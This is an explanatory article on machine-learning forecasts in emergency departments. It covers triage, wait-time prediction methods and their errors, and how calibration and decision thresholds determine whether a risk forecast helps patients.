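# Machine-learning forecasts in emergency departments: effects on patients and the risks of acting on predicted waits

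## What emergency departments forecast, and how patients move through them

An emergency department treats people who arrive without an appointment, at any hour, with anything from a sprained wrist to a cardiac arrest. Its staff cannot control how many people come or how ill they are, so hospitals try to forecast what they will face. Many researchers and some hospitals now do this with machine-learning models, which find patterns in the records of past patients and apply them to current ones. The models forecast how long a patient will wait, how crowded the department will become, whether a patient will need a ward bed, and whether a patient is likely to deteriorate or die. How useful each forecast is depends on what is delaying patients.

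### Arrival and triage

Patients walk in or come by ambulance. An ambulance crew stays with its patient until hospital staff take over. The standard of the UK's Royal College of Emergency Medicine is that most handovers should happen within 15 minutes of the ambulance's arrival, and all of them within an hour (Higginson and Smith, 2025, *Emergency Department Crowding*).

The next step is triage, the first assessment, in which a nurse usually decides how urgently the patient must be seen. In the United States, 94% of departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least), according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). The nurse assigns a level in four steps. First, patients who need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing, get level 1. Second, patients who are likely to deteriorate, newly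 confused, or in severe pain or distress get level 2. Third, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource everyone else will use. Any number of blood tests counts as one resource, and a blood test plus a chest X-ray counts as two. Patients who should need none get level 5, those who need one get level 4, and the rest get level 3. Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs and reconsiders the level if, for example, an adult's pulse is above 100 or oxygen saturation is below 92%.

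So the nurse already forecasts the patient's risk of deterioration, and then the resources the patient will need. According to the handbook, nurses' accuracy in predicting deterioration is about 43%, which helps explain why developers want to offer a model at this point. Crowding also distorts triage levels. The handbook reports that nurses have set levels according to how many beds were free, and that colleagues press them to downgrade patients when the department is full. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Wang, Qasem and colleagues (2026) reviewed 32 studies, 18 of which used triage or similar urgency variables as inputs. If some of those levels reflect the supply of beds, a model trained on them may underestimate how ill patients were when beds were short.

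The ESI sets the order in which patients should be seen, but no time limit. The Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales also give each level a time within which a doctor should see the patient.

### The wait, the tests and the decision

The wait to be seen runs from triage to the first consultation with a doctor or other treating clinician. Patients are seen by urgency rather than order of arrival, so a level 2 patient who comes in at noon goes ahead of a level 4 patient who has waited since ten. Hospitals record patients who leave before a clinician sees them as having left without being seen (LWBS). They make up about 2% of US emergency department patients, according to Goldman's (2026) Axios article *Americans spend more than 2.5 hours in the ER*.

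After a clinician examines them, patients wait again for blood results, a scan or a specialist's opinion. The clinician then decides whether to discharge, transfer or admit them. Most go home, and about 10% of the more than 140 million US visits in 2021 led to admission, according to *An Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Predicting Emergency Department Overcrowding*.

Becker's Hospital Review's *ED visit times, by state* gives a national median visit of 162 minutes for American patients who go home, for the year to September 2025, with a range from 110 in North Dakota to 303 in Washington, D.C. The number comes from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the largest public health insurance programmes. The caption to the article's map gives 153 minutes instead, does not explain the difference, and wrongly calls the figure a wait time. Quality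 Reporting Center's *Rural Emergency Hospital Quality Reporting Public Reporting Preview Quick Reference Guide* (2026) describes the measure as the median time from arrival to departure for discharged patients. It therefore includes the examination and tests as well as the waiting, and excludes every admitted patient. The 162-minute version also excludes psychiatric patients and transfers.

Admitted patients stay much longer, mostly because of boarding, the time they spend in the emergency department because no ward bed is free. The Emergency Nurses Association (2025) measures boarding from the decision to admit until the patient leaves the department. In the UK data of Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), the decision came after 3.5 hours for the average medical admission and the whole stay lasted 9.7 hours, so nearly two-thirds of the stay came after the decision. In the United States, HealthDay's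 *ED boarding time varies considerably across hospitals* (2026) reports that 53.6% of about 492,000 patients admitted to general medical services boarded for at least four hours.

*Waiting for a bed, but not for care*, from the U-M Institute for Healthcare Policy and Innovation, describes how inpatient teams at some hospitals take over patients who are still in the emergency department, so ward care can begin before a bed is free. In the same American data, 17.3% of the patients went four hours or more without such a takeover, a far smaller share than waited that long for a bed.

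Official statistics will soon cover delays at several points in the visit. CMS's *Emergency Care Access & Timeliness (HOQR)* defines a measure of the share of visits in which the patient waited over an hour for a treatment room, left without an evaluation, boarded for over four hours or stayed for over eight hours. According to CMS's *Upcoming Emergency Care Access and Timeliness (ECAT) eCQM*, hospitals may report the measure from January 2027 and must report it from January 2028, and it is set to replace the median visit time.

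### Why full wards lengthen the wait at the front door

*A conceptual model of emergency department crowding* (Asplin and colleagues, 2003) divides the problem into input (the people who arrive), throughput (their care inside the department) and output (their departure, home or to a ward). All three affect how many treatment rooms are free.

A department with 20 rooms, in which each patient occupies a room for three hours, can take between six and seven new patients an hour. If five arrive each hour, nobody waits long. But if eight of the rooms are occupied by admitted patients who have no ward bed to go to, the other 12 can take only four new patients an hour. The queue then grows by one person every hour, even though patients arrive at the same rate and the doctors work as fast as before. After six hours, six people are in the waiting room, and the next arrival of ordinary urgency faces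 a wait of an hour and a half.

Real departments behave much like this. *Access Block and Accountability Failure*, from the Canadian Association of Emergency Physicians, describes acutely ill people deteriorating in waiting rooms while inpatients occupy the stretchers, and ambulance crews who cannot answer the next call because they cannot unload their patients. In HealthDay's *More ER patients waiting hours, days for a hospital bed*, Alex Janke, an emergency physician at the University of Michigan, calls the growth in long boarding times "the most important driver" of crowding and long waits. Higginson and Smith say that for a department to meet the UK's four-hour standard, patients who are waiting for admission or have been referred to a specialty should occupy no more than 10% of its cubicles.

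Part of the problem is that arrivals peak in the morning and early evening, while wards discharge patients late in the day, as King, Farrington and colleagues (2022) note in *Machine learning for real-time aggregated prediction of hospital admission for emergency patients*. A hospital can therefore have enough beds over 24 hours and still run out every afternoon.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how boarding, crowding and bed shortages affect one another. Howlett and colleagues argue that boarding uses up beds, because patients who board longer then stay longer on the ward, and that a hospital which cleared its backlog once and then kept up would have more room. That may be true, but a patient with complicated needs may both wait longer for a ward bed and stay in it longer, which would produce the same pattern. Higginson and Smith mainly blame a lack of beds. They also see little evidence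 that measures aimed at arrivals do much to reduce crowding, which is a reason to be cautious about the benefits of any forecast whose main effect is to send patients elsewhere.

### The four forecasts and who uses them

Patients are most likely to see the forecast of an individual's wait. *Impact of announced wait time information on emergency department overcrowding mitigation*, by Zou, Zhang and colleagues, reports that health services in England, New South Wales and Alberta, among others, post predicted waits on websites or apps. The posted wait is often a single figure for the whole department, so readers have to guess how it applies to them. In *Displaying emergency patient estimated wait times*, Walker, Stephenson and colleagues asked patients, paramedics and administrators in and around Melbourne how they would use a predicted wait. People at home could pick another hospital or try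 a family doctor, and people already in the waiting room could get some food or find someone to collect the children. Paramedics could choose between hospitals, decide whether a patient needs more pain relief, or call for a crew to relieve them. Most patients wanted to know the time from triage to seeing a doctor, but paramedics wanted to know the time from arrival at the door until the patient is off their stretcher, so a single display cannot serve both well.

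A crowding forecast predicts how many patients the whole department will hold, or how many will be boarding, some hours from now. Wang and colleagues reviewed studies that forecast crowding from one hour to a day ahead, using inputs such as current occupancy, recent arrivals and the weather. If the warning comes early enough, the nurse in charge and the hospital's managers can call in staff, open extra space or press the wards to discharge patients earlier. Over months and years, health authorities can use projected waits to decide where to put staff and money, as *Emergency department wait time in Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada* argues.

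Admission forecasts start with individual patients, but the people who use them mostly want a total. King and colleagues built a system at a London teaching hospital that emails bed planners four times a day with the number of beds that emergency patients will need over the next four and eight hours. It estimates each patient's chance of admission, combines those chances, and adds an allowance for patients who have not yet arrived. The planners asked for totals because they have to find the same number of beds whichever patients are admitted. Twenty patients who each have a 20% chance of admission will need four beds on average, even though each is unlikely to be admitted, and there is about a 9% chance that seven or more will need one (if the cases are independent). Planners can use the range of likely totals to decide whether to hold beds back or release them, and may have to cancel fewer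 planned operations.

The forecast of deterioration or death goes to the triage nurse or the treating doctor, who can raise the patient's triage level, repeat the vital signs sooner, or move the patient to a room with a monitor. Of the four forecasts, this one is closest to a clinical decision. When rooms are scarce and the model wrongly scores a patient as high-risk, that patient moves up the queue and another waits longer.

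### Ranking patients and stating the right risk

Researchers judge a predicted wait, given in minutes, by how far it is from the actual wait. Forecasts of admission and deterioration are usually probabilities, which are judged on discrimination and calibration, and a model can do well on one but poorly on the other. Discrimination is how well a model ranks higher-risk patients above lower-risk ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely the predicted risks match the actual rates of the outcome. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk will have the outcome.

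Suppose there are ten patients in the department and two will need admission. A model gives those two patients probabilities of 90% and 80%, and gives the other eight 60% each. The admitted patient has the higher score in all 16 possible pairings of an admitted patient with one who goes home, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. But the ten probabilities add up to 6.5 admissions, so a planner who relied on them would hold six or seven beds for two people. With ten patients, an overestimate like this could be chance, but if it happened across thousands, the model would be badly calibrated. Halving every probability would lower the total to 3.25, much closer to the actual two, but would not change the AUROC, because the patients would still be ranked in the same order.

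A nurse choosing between two patients only needs a model to rank their risks correctly (discrimination), but anyone who adds risks up, or acts when a risk passes a cut-off, needs the predicted risks to match how often the outcome occurs (calibration). King and colleagues check both, but many others do not. Wang and colleagues found that studies report calibration less often than discrimination or the size of the errors.

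### Telling whether a forecast helped

An accurate forecast may still do nothing for patients, so researchers have to test its effect by comparing care with the forecast against care without it. The simplest way is a before-and-after study. *The effects of publishing emergency department wait time on patient utilization patterns* (Xie and Youash, 2011), for example, compared waits at two emergency departments before and after the public could see them. But anything else that changed between the two periods can also affect the comparison. If a tool goes live in March, waits may fall because the flu season is ending. Hospitals may also introduce a tool when waits are unusually bad, and waits tend to improve after such periods anyway. A randomised trial assigns the forecast to patients, days or hospitals by chance. Both groups then go through the same winter and the same staff shortages, so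 if the groups are large enough, a difference too big to be luck is good evidence that the forecast caused it. Trials in emergency departments are harder because patients share a queue, and moving one forward pushes another back, possibly one in the comparison group. Randomising whole days or whole hospitals avoids most of this problem but requires many of them.

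## How a waiting time is predicted and how large the errors are

A forecast of a patient's wait uses the data in the hospital's computer when the patient registers or finishes triage. These are usually the triage level, the hour and day, the number of people already waiting and how long recent patients waited. Some hospitals add the number of staff on duty. Most methods predict a single number of minutes. Some give only a category, such as more or less than half an hour, and a few give a range of times with probabilities. The simplest methods use only recent waits, and many hospitals still post these forecasts.

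### Forecasts from recent waits

A rolling average is the mean wait of everyone who started treatment in the last few hours. American hospitals that post waits usually use a four-hour window, according to *Probabilistic Forecasting of Patient Waiting Times in an Emergency Department* (Arora, Taylor and Mak, 2020). Zou and colleagues used three hours when they compared forecasting methods in a simulation of three Hong Kong departments.

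In the earlier example, boarding patients occupy eight of the department's 20 rooms. One patient arrives every 12 minutes, staff can take in one every 15, and a queue starts to form at noon. Between 3:15 and 6 pm, staff call in 12 patients. The first has waited 39 minutes, the next 42, and so on up to 72. These waits add up to 666 minutes, so the three-hour rolling average at 6 pm is 55.5 minutes.

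A woman who arrives at 6 pm finds six people ahead of her, and staff call in the first of them as she arrives. The sixth goes in at 7:15 and she goes in at 7:30, after 90 minutes. The forecast, an average of the last 12 recorded waits, was 55.5 minutes. That was 34.5 minutes too low, even though nothing unexpected happened. The average lagged because a wait is recorded only when it ends. The patient who went in at 6 pm had arrived at 4:48, when the queue was shorter, and the first of the 12 had arrived at 2:36. Late in the evening, when the queue is shrinking, the same lag makes the average too high.

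Exponential smoothing reduces the lag by giving recent patients more weight. Each time a patient goes in, the computer calculates

new forecast = 0.3 × latest wait + 0.7 × previous forecast

where 0.3 is the value that Zou and colleagues chose. In the example this gives 65 minutes at 6 pm. A still simpler method posts the wait of the last patient called in, which is 72 minutes here. It reacts fastest, but a single unusual patient can throw it off.

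The 18 public hospitals in Hong Kong that post waits use the 95th percentile of recent waits, the time within which 95% of recent patients started treatment. When the queue is steady, this figure is too high for about 19 patients in 20. In the example, this cautious method gives about 70 minutes, which is still 20 minutes too short because the figure can never exceed the longest wait that has already ended.

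*Standards for measuring and reporting emergency department wait times*, from the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP), recommends that hospitals report another number, the longest time that any current patient has been waiting, and update it at least hourly. Just after 6 pm, that would be 60 minutes, for the patient who arrived at 5 pm. This number measures the present queue, and a reader who takes it for a forecast will expect too short a wait.

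### Regression and the length of the queue

None of these methods counts the people in the waiting room. With six people ahead and one going in every 15 minutes, simple multiplication gives 90 minutes, which in the example is exactly right. Linear regression brings such counts into the forecast:

wait = b₀ + b₁ × people waiting + b₂ × average recent wait + …

The computer chooses the weights (the b's) that make the squared errors on past patients as small as possible. An early regression by Hemaya and Locker missed by 29 minutes on average at a department where the mean wait was 64.6, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Study: How Accurate Are Predicted ED Waiting Times?*

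Hospitals can feed in dozens of inputs, many of which overlap, and a regression with too many of them starts to fit accidents in the old data. The lasso is a regression that discards inputs which do not earn their place. It minimises

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)² + λ Σ |βⱼ|

where yᵢ is the actual wait of past patient i, xᵢ is the list of that patient's inputs and β is the list of weights. The first term is the average squared error. The second charges for every weight that is not zero, at a rate λ that the researchers tune on held-out data. If an input barely improves the forecast, the charge outweighs the gain and its weight drops to zero.

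Ang, Kwasnick and colleagues (2016), in *Accurate Emergency Department Wait Time Prediction*, added inputs from queueing theory and called the result Q-Lasso. The most important kind of input is a workload divided by the rate at which staff get through it. For example, six people divided by four an hour gives an hour and a half. San Mateo Medical Center in California put the forecast on its website and in its triage room. The forecast's mean squared error there was over 30% lower than that of the best rolling average, mostly because it corrected forecasts that were too short. A 30% cut in mean squared error is a cut of about 16% when the error is expressed in minutes, because the square root of 0.7 is about 0.84.

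In an article for Stanford's business school, Xavier (2017) reports that at San Mateo the most common method was often off by up to 90 minutes. Q-Lasso was still off by 17 minutes to an hour at the four hospitals where the team tested it. The number of nurses on duty was mostly irrelevant as an input. According to the researchers, hospitals already schedule staff for the busy hours, so the hour of the day gave the model the same information. Extra nurses may still shorten waits, but a forecasting model is not suited to testing whether they do.

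### Forests and neural networks

A linear regression adds up the effects of its inputs, so it misses cases where one input changes the effect of another, unless someone adds a term for that combination. For example, ten people in the waiting room may mean a long wait at 3 am but a short one at noon. A decision tree can capture this by using a series of yes-or-no questions (are more than eight people waiting? is it after midnight?) to divide past patients into small, similar groups. Its forecast for a new patient is the average wait in the matching group. A random forest averages the forecasts of hundreds of such trees, each built from a random sample of past patients, with a random selection of inputs considered at each question. A neural network passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple non-linear step after each. Training adjusts the weights until the errors on past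 patients stop shrinking.

More complex models have improved predictions surprisingly little. In the Hong Kong simulation, linear regression and a neural network both had clearly lower errors than the four methods that use only recent waits. But the simulated departments treated patients strictly in order of arrival, so queue length was a better predictor of the wait than it would be in a real department. At 12 Australian hospitals, researchers found a negligible difference between random forests and linear regression. The information a model uses about the queue and the patient seems to matter more than the model's complexity.

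### Forecasting a range of waits

Patients can't tell from a single predicted time how far off it might be. A quantile forecast gives a time and the probability that the wait will be shorter. The 50% quantile is the median. If a patient's 95% quantile is three hours, the patient has a 1 in 20 chance of waiting longer.

Quantile regression produces such forecasts by changing how much weight it gives to underestimates and overestimates. For the 95% quantile, each minute of underestimate has a weight of 0.95 and each minute of overestimate has a weight of 0.05. Because underestimates count 19 times as much, the total weighted error is smallest when 95% of waits fall below the forecast. For the median, the two weights are equal.

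Arora and colleagues used a quantile regression forest, which estimates the whole distribution at once. Suppose a new patient ends up in a group with five past patients who waited 20, 35, 50, 80 and 190 minutes. An ordinary tree would average them and forecast 75 minutes, which is longer than three of the five waited. A quantile forest keeps all five waits and puts the chance of a wait of 50 minutes or less at 60%, and of 80 minutes or less at 80%. Over the whole forest (500 trees in this case) the calculation is

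F(y) = Σ wᵢ × [1 if yᵢ ≤ y, otherwise 0]

where F(y) is the chance that the wait is at most y minutes, and wᵢ is the weight of past patient i, which grows with how often that patient shares a group with the new one.

One patient in their test data was a 90-year-old man who registered at 19:39 on a Monday in April 2018. The model forecast a wait of 110 minutes, with a 20% chance of under 45 minutes, a 40% chance of 45 minutes to two hours and a 40% chance of more than two hours. He waited 104 minutes. After a nurse assessed him at 19:57, the model used his triage category and the latest queue to forecast another 79 minutes, and the chance of more than two hours fell to 22%. He waited another 86. Both forecasts were within seven minutes of his actual wait, but the initial 40% chance of more than two hours would also have been useful to somebody deciding whether to send a relative home.

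A quantile forecast has been in public use in Ontario since the middle of the last decade. *Waiting for Dr. Godot* (Strobel, 2023) describes its use at Niagara Health, a group of three emergency departments and two urgent care centres. Niagara Health hired a company called Oculys to forecast the 90th percentile of the wait, meaning the time that nine in ten patients should wait less than. The algorithm makes a new forecast every six minutes, and the display rounds it to a block of 30 minutes, mostly downwards, so a forecast of 86 minutes appears as 60. The display never goes below 30 minutes or above 300 (180 at the urgent care centres), so a patient facing a seven-hour wait sees five hours. Strobel also noticed that the algorithm produced values just above each half-hour mark more often than others, which the company's staff did not seem to know. Patients who read "60 minutes" are unlikely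 to guess that it is based on a 90th percentile, or that rounding may have taken up to 26 minutes off it.

To check quantile forecasts, researchers count how many waits fell below them. About 95% of waits should be below the 95% quantile. Arora and colleagues found that the quantile forest and quantile regression came close to the expected shares, while the four-hour window did much worse. But they pooled all patients, and a forecast that is too low every evening and too high every morning can still pass this check. Which quantile a hospital should act on depends on the consequences of predicting too short or too long a wait.

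### How large the errors are in practice

Arora and colleagues made the fairest comparison of methods, because they gave every model except the rolling averages the same inputs. They fitted the models to visits from 2014 to 2017 at a large public hospital in the UK and tested them on 2018. They left out the most urgent patients, whom doctors see at once. The remaining 95% waited 87 minutes on average from registration to treatment.

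| Method | Average error at registration (minutes) | Average error after initial assessment (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the most similar past patients | 45.1 | 41.9 |
| Rolling average, four hours | 42.5 | 40.2 |
| Rolling average, best window | 39.8 | 37.2 |
| Q-Lasso | 37.1 | 33.0 |
| Quantile regression | 36.0 | 33.9 |
| Quantile regression forest | 35.1 | 31.5 |

The best method beat the American convention by about seven minutes and quantile regression by less than one minute. Forecasts made after the initial assessment are better partly because some of the wait is already over, and partly because the model can then use the triage category and a fresh count of the queue. The method that looks up similar past patients had all the inputs but still did worse than a plain rolling average, so good inputs do not guarantee a good forecast.

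The Australian researchers had far more data, covering 1.9 million visits to ten hospitals in Melbourne and two in Queensland from 2017 to 2019. They trained models on the first two years and tested them on the third. The triage level was by far the most influential input, followed by the hour of arrival and the average wait of the last four patients. Predictions based on rolling averages were consistently too low. One likely reason is that very urgent patients are seen almost immediately, and their short waits lower the average used to predict everyone else's.

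The random forests, fitted separately to each hospital, had median errors of 22.6 to 44.0 minutes. General models covering many hospitals had median errors of about 34 to 44 minutes, depending on the method and the test hospitals. Patients, paramedics and administrators had asked for forecasts within 30 minutes of the actual wait, and the hospital-specific models were that accurate 40% to 63% of the time.

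These errors are large for hospitals whose median waits were only 24 to 54 minutes. If a hospital told every patient that the wait would be zero, its median error would equal its median wait, so median errors across the 12 hospitals would also range from 24 to 54 minutes. This range and the range of the models' errors do not pair up hospital by hospital, but the models' advantage on this measure was clearly modest. Linear regression and random forests predict the mean wait, which a few very long waits pull well above the median. They will therefore often overestimate a typical patient's wait, but their errors on long waits will be smaller than those of a zero forecast.

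Models were also usually less accurate at hospitals other than their own. The researchers tested each hospital's random forest at the 11 others, making 132 pairings. The error was significantly higher than at the home hospital in 97 pairings, by up to 39.6 minutes, and lower in 22. A hospital that buys a ready-made model should therefore expect to refit it to its own records. Accuracy changed less over time: at three hospitals, the median errors of models from 2017 and 2018 changed by no more than six minutes in the first half of 2020. But fewer patients came to emergency departments there during the pandemic lockdowns, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform in a sudden surge, when a forecast would be most useful.

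Wang (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning models for prolonged Emergency Department wait time prediction*, predicted whether a patient would wait at least 30 minutes, rather than the length of the wait. The data covered 177,665 visits by ESI level 3 patients to one American hospital, and the wait was that long in 48% of them. Five algorithms, from logistic regression (a regression for yes-or-no outcomes) to a neural network, each classified 74% or 75% of test cases correctly, with AUROCs from 0.78 to 0.81. They missed about one in five of the long waits, and about 29% of their predictions of a long wait were wrong.

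The models' 75% accuracy was only 8 percentage points higher than a simple rule based on how patients arrived would have achieved. Of the patients who came by ambulance, 83% waited less than 30 minutes, compared with 39% of those who came by car. According to the hospital's counts, predicting a short wait for every ambulance patient and a long wait for everyone else would have been right 67% of the time, without any machine learning. The models recorded crowding at just three levels and included neither the number of people waiting nor any recent waits, which may be why five very different algorithms reached similar accuracy.

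*Posted Emergency Department Wait Times Are Not Always Accurate* (Jouriles, Simon and colleagues, 2013) compared the posted and actual waits of 8,889 patients at four emergency departments in one hospital system. At a teaching hospital with 5,000 emergency patients a month, the average difference was 31.5 minutes, with a standard deviation of 61.2 minutes. At three departments with fewer than 2,000 patients a month, the average differences were between 1.3 and 8.6 minutes, but the standard deviations were between 12 and 24 minutes, so the posted wait could still be inaccurate for individual patients.

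### Where the errors come from

Hospitals have incomplete data on the waits of patients who leave before a clinician sees them. *Self-reporting and screening* (Yefenof, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes patients who announce their departure from those who leave without telling anyone. If a woman tells the desk after 60 minutes that she is going home, the hospital learns only that her wait would have been longer than 60 minutes. Statisticians call such a wait right-censored. If a man leaves without telling anyone, staff find out when they call his name. They then know how long he would have waited, but not when he left.

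Leaving out patients who left before being seen makes waits look shorter than they were. In a small example, five patients go in after 30, 50, 70, 100 and 140 minutes, and two others announce that they are leaving, one after 60 minutes and one after 80. The median of the five recorded waits is 70 minutes. The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique for censored data, counts the two leavers as waiting until they go. After the first patient goes in, 6/7 of the patients are still waiting, and after the second, 5/6 of those remain. The first leaver then drops out of the count, leaving four patients, of whom 3/4 are still waiting after the third goes in at 70 minutes. Multiplying the fractions gives an estimated 54% of patients who would wait longer than 70 minutes. This share falls below half when the next patient goes in at 100 minutes, so the estimated median is 100 minutes.

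The method assumes that how long people are willing to wait is unrelated to how long they would have had to wait. Yefenof and colleagues consider this reasonable if patients at each level of urgency are analysed separately. It is less plausible if people leave early because they see a packed waiting room. Most forecasting studies make no correction for patients who leave. The Australian researchers removed 133,204 such patients, nearly 7% of the total, and Wang excluded every visit without a recorded wait. Since long waits are the main reason people leave, models trained on the remaining patients will tend to underestimate waits at the busiest times.

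Patients who arrive later can also lengthen a wait that has already begun. If two level 2 patients come in by ambulance after the woman in the first example sits down, each takes one of the 15-minute slots, and she waits two hours instead of an hour and a half. A model can estimate how many urgent patients usually arrive on a weekday evening, but it cannot reliably predict whether two will come tonight. More data on the current queue would not remove this error, which is a good reason to give patients a range.

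Some inputs arrive late, and others are incomplete or wrong. If a doctor sees a patient at 5:40 but records it at 6:10, the patient stays in the queue count for an extra half hour and the recorded wait is half an hour too long. Arora and colleagues had no staff rota, so they worked out hourly staffing from the codes of the people who discharged patients. A live system could not complete that count until the hour was over. They also discarded almost a quarter of the hospital's 454,983 records because of missing fields, faulty times or implausible values, but a live system would have to handle patients with incomplete records.

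### What an average error hides

Suppose two models each forecast the waits of ten patients. The first is off by 20 minutes for every patient. The second is off by five minutes for nine patients, but predicts a one-hour wait for the tenth, who waits 3 hours and 35 minutes. Both have an average error of 20 minutes. The second model looks better by the median error, which the Australian researchers reported (5 minutes against 20). It looks worse by the root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error (49 minutes against 20). A hospital that compares models on only one of these measures could easily pick the wrong one.

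Real models make their largest errors on the longest waits. Arora and colleagues plotted each patient's forecast error against the actual wait and found the smallest errors near the median of 73 minutes and much larger ones for patients who waited many hours. Very long waits are rare, so a model has few examples to learn from, and a model that minimises its average error does well by predicting waits close to the typical one. Patients who wait longest also most need a warning so they can arrange food, medicine or childcare, and their condition has the most time to get worse.

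Researchers also remove some of these patients before calculating the errors. The Australian team dropped about 13,600 visits with unusually long waits, which it attributed mainly to data-entry mistakes, and Arora and colleagues dropped waits of 14 hours or more. Many of those records probably were mistakes, but in a department where patients board overnight, some extreme waits will be real. Predicting a category doesn't solve the problem either, because a correct prediction of "30 minutes or more" counts the same for a wait of half an hour as for one of five hours. In Wang's data, the patients with a long wait had a median of 95 minutes, and a quarter of them waited more than 161.

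## What a miscalibrated forecast does to a decision

A forecast affects patients only when someone acts on it. Staff usually act when a predicted risk passes a cut-off, so the size of an error matters less than whether it moves a patient across that cut-off. If the cut-off is 10% and a model predicts a 50% risk for a patient whose true risk is 20%, staff still act, as they would have with the correct figure. But if it predicts 7% when the true risk is 11%, the patient misses care that the hospital meant to provide.

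### The risk at which acting is worthwhile

Suppose a triage nurse can move a patient to a room with a monitor. If the patient is going to deteriorate, the move brings a benefit, B. If not, it does some harm, H, mostly to whoever else needed the room. For a patient whose risk of deteriorating is p, the average result of the move is

p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is positive when p is above

pt = H / (H + B)

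which is the threshold probability. If the benefit of a needed move is nine times the harm of a needless one, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a threshold can also be read as the number of false positives that are acceptable for each true positive, which is nine in this case. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of risk prediction models*, give the example of a doctor with a 20% threshold, who might say "I would not do more than five biopsies to find one cancer".

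Net benefit uses the same trade-off to score a model on a whole group of patients:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × pt/(1 − pt)

N is the number of patients. TP (true positives) is the number above the threshold who have the outcome, and FP (false positives) is the number above it who do not. The last fraction equals H/B. At a 10% threshold it is 1/9, so each false positive offsets a ninth of a true positive. A net benefit of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one true positive in every 100 patients with no false positives. The net benefit of acting on nobody is zero.

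Hoessly (2026) warns in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none* that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold does not reflect the real harms and benefits of the action. In an emergency department, those harms and benefits change during the day. Moving a patient into a monitored room needlessly does little harm when three are empty, but may seriously harm another patient when only one is left. The right threshold therefore rises as the department fills, even if no patient's risk has changed.

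### The same ranking with three different results

This example uses 1,000 patients and a threshold of 10%. The true risk of deterioration is 20% for 200 patients, 8% for 300 and 2% for 500. On average 40, 24 and 10 patients in these groups will deteriorate, 74 in all. The table compares a calibrated model with one that doubles every risk and one that divides every risk by 2.5.

| Model | Predicted risks | Patients above 10% | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
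|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 20%, 8%, 2% | 200 | 40 | 160 | 0.022 |
| Doubles every risk | 40%, 16%, 4% | 500 | 64 | 436 | 0.016 |
| Divides every risk by 2.5 | 8%, 3.2%, 0.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the calibrated model, the calculation is 0.040 − 0.160 × 1/9 = 0.022. All three models have an AUROC of 0.75, so a reader of a study that reported only the AUROC could not tell them apart.

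With the calibrated model, staff monitor 200 patients, 40 of whom deteriorate. Another 34, nearly half of all who deteriorate, are among the 800 patients whom staff do not monitor. Correcting the probabilities would not identify these 34 at this threshold, because the model cannot distinguish them from the other patients in their groups.

With the doubled risks, staff also monitor the 300 patients in the middle group. They catch 24 more deteriorations but make 276 needless moves. At nine needless moves to one true positive, those moves cancel the benefit of about 31 true positives, more than the 24 gained. A hospital that would accept this trade has set its threshold too high. The formula probably also understates the harm in a crowded department, because it counts every needless move as equally harmful even though the 200 patients at highest risk now compete with 300 others for monitored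 rooms.

With the risks divided by 2.5, nobody passes the threshold, and all 74 patients deteriorate without a monitor. The score is zero, the same as for acting on nobody, but a department without a model would still act on some patients because its nurses already pick out those who look ill. If the low predicted risks reassure the nurses, patients may be worse off than if the hospital had never bought the model.

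Doctors have faced the doubling problem in practice. *Calibration* (2019), an opinion article in *BMC Medicine*, describes a comparison of two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk in two million British patients. The models ranked patients almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the older Framingham score. QRISK2 was well calibrated, but the Framingham version overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the Framingham version would select 206, nearly twice as many, despite its slightly better ranking.

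### When a model is worse than no model

Van Calster and Vickers simulated 500,000 patients at a time, with event rates of 1%, 20% and 70% and AUROCs from 0.57 to 0.998. They then distorted the correct risks without changing how patients ranked. Every distortion lowered net benefit. The loss was smaller when the model discriminated well or when the decision threshold was close to the event rate.

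Some miscalibrated models did worse than a rule that ignores the model and treats either every patient or none. This happened when a model overestimated risk and the threshold was above the event rate, or when it underestimated risk and the threshold was below the event rate. Predicted risks that were too close to the average also lowered net benefit, but never below that of such a rule.

Hoessly shows why with a rule that requires only a count of outcomes. Using a model is better than acting on nobody if and only if the event rate among patients above the threshold is higher than the threshold. It is better than acting on everybody if and only if the event rate among patients below the threshold is lower than the threshold. In the example, 64 of the 500 patients selected by the doubled risks deteriorate. This rate of 12.8% is above the 10% threshold, so using the model is still better than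 acting on nobody. If the hospital's threshold were 15%, the model would select the same 500 patients, but their event rate would be below the threshold and net benefit would fall to about −0.013.

The model that divides risks by 2.5 does harm at low thresholds. At a 4% threshold, staff would act only on the 200 patients with the highest risk. But 4.25% of the other 800 deteriorate, which is above the threshold, so the hospital would do slightly better to act on everyone.

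A yes-or-no decision with a single risk threshold only needs predicted risks to be calibrated at that threshold. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* proves that when the event rate rises with a model's score, the rescalings that are calibrated at the threshold have the highest net benefit. But a hospital that changes its threshold as it fills up needs the risks to be calibrated across the range of thresholds it uses.

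### Which predicted wait to act on

A wait is a number of minutes rather than a yes or no, but similar reasoning applies. Let U be the cost of each minute by which a forecast is too short, and O the cost of each minute by which it is too long. Raising the forecast by one minute saves U if the actual wait turns out to be longer, and costs O if it turns out to be shorter. It is worth raising the forecast until the chance that the wait will be shorter reaches

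U / (U + O)

The right quantile of the predicted wait to act on depends on how harmful it is to forecast too short a wait rather than too long a one. If the two errors are equally harmful, it is the median. If a minute too short is three times as harmful as a minute too long, it is the 75% quantile, and if it is nine times as harmful, it is the 90% quantile.

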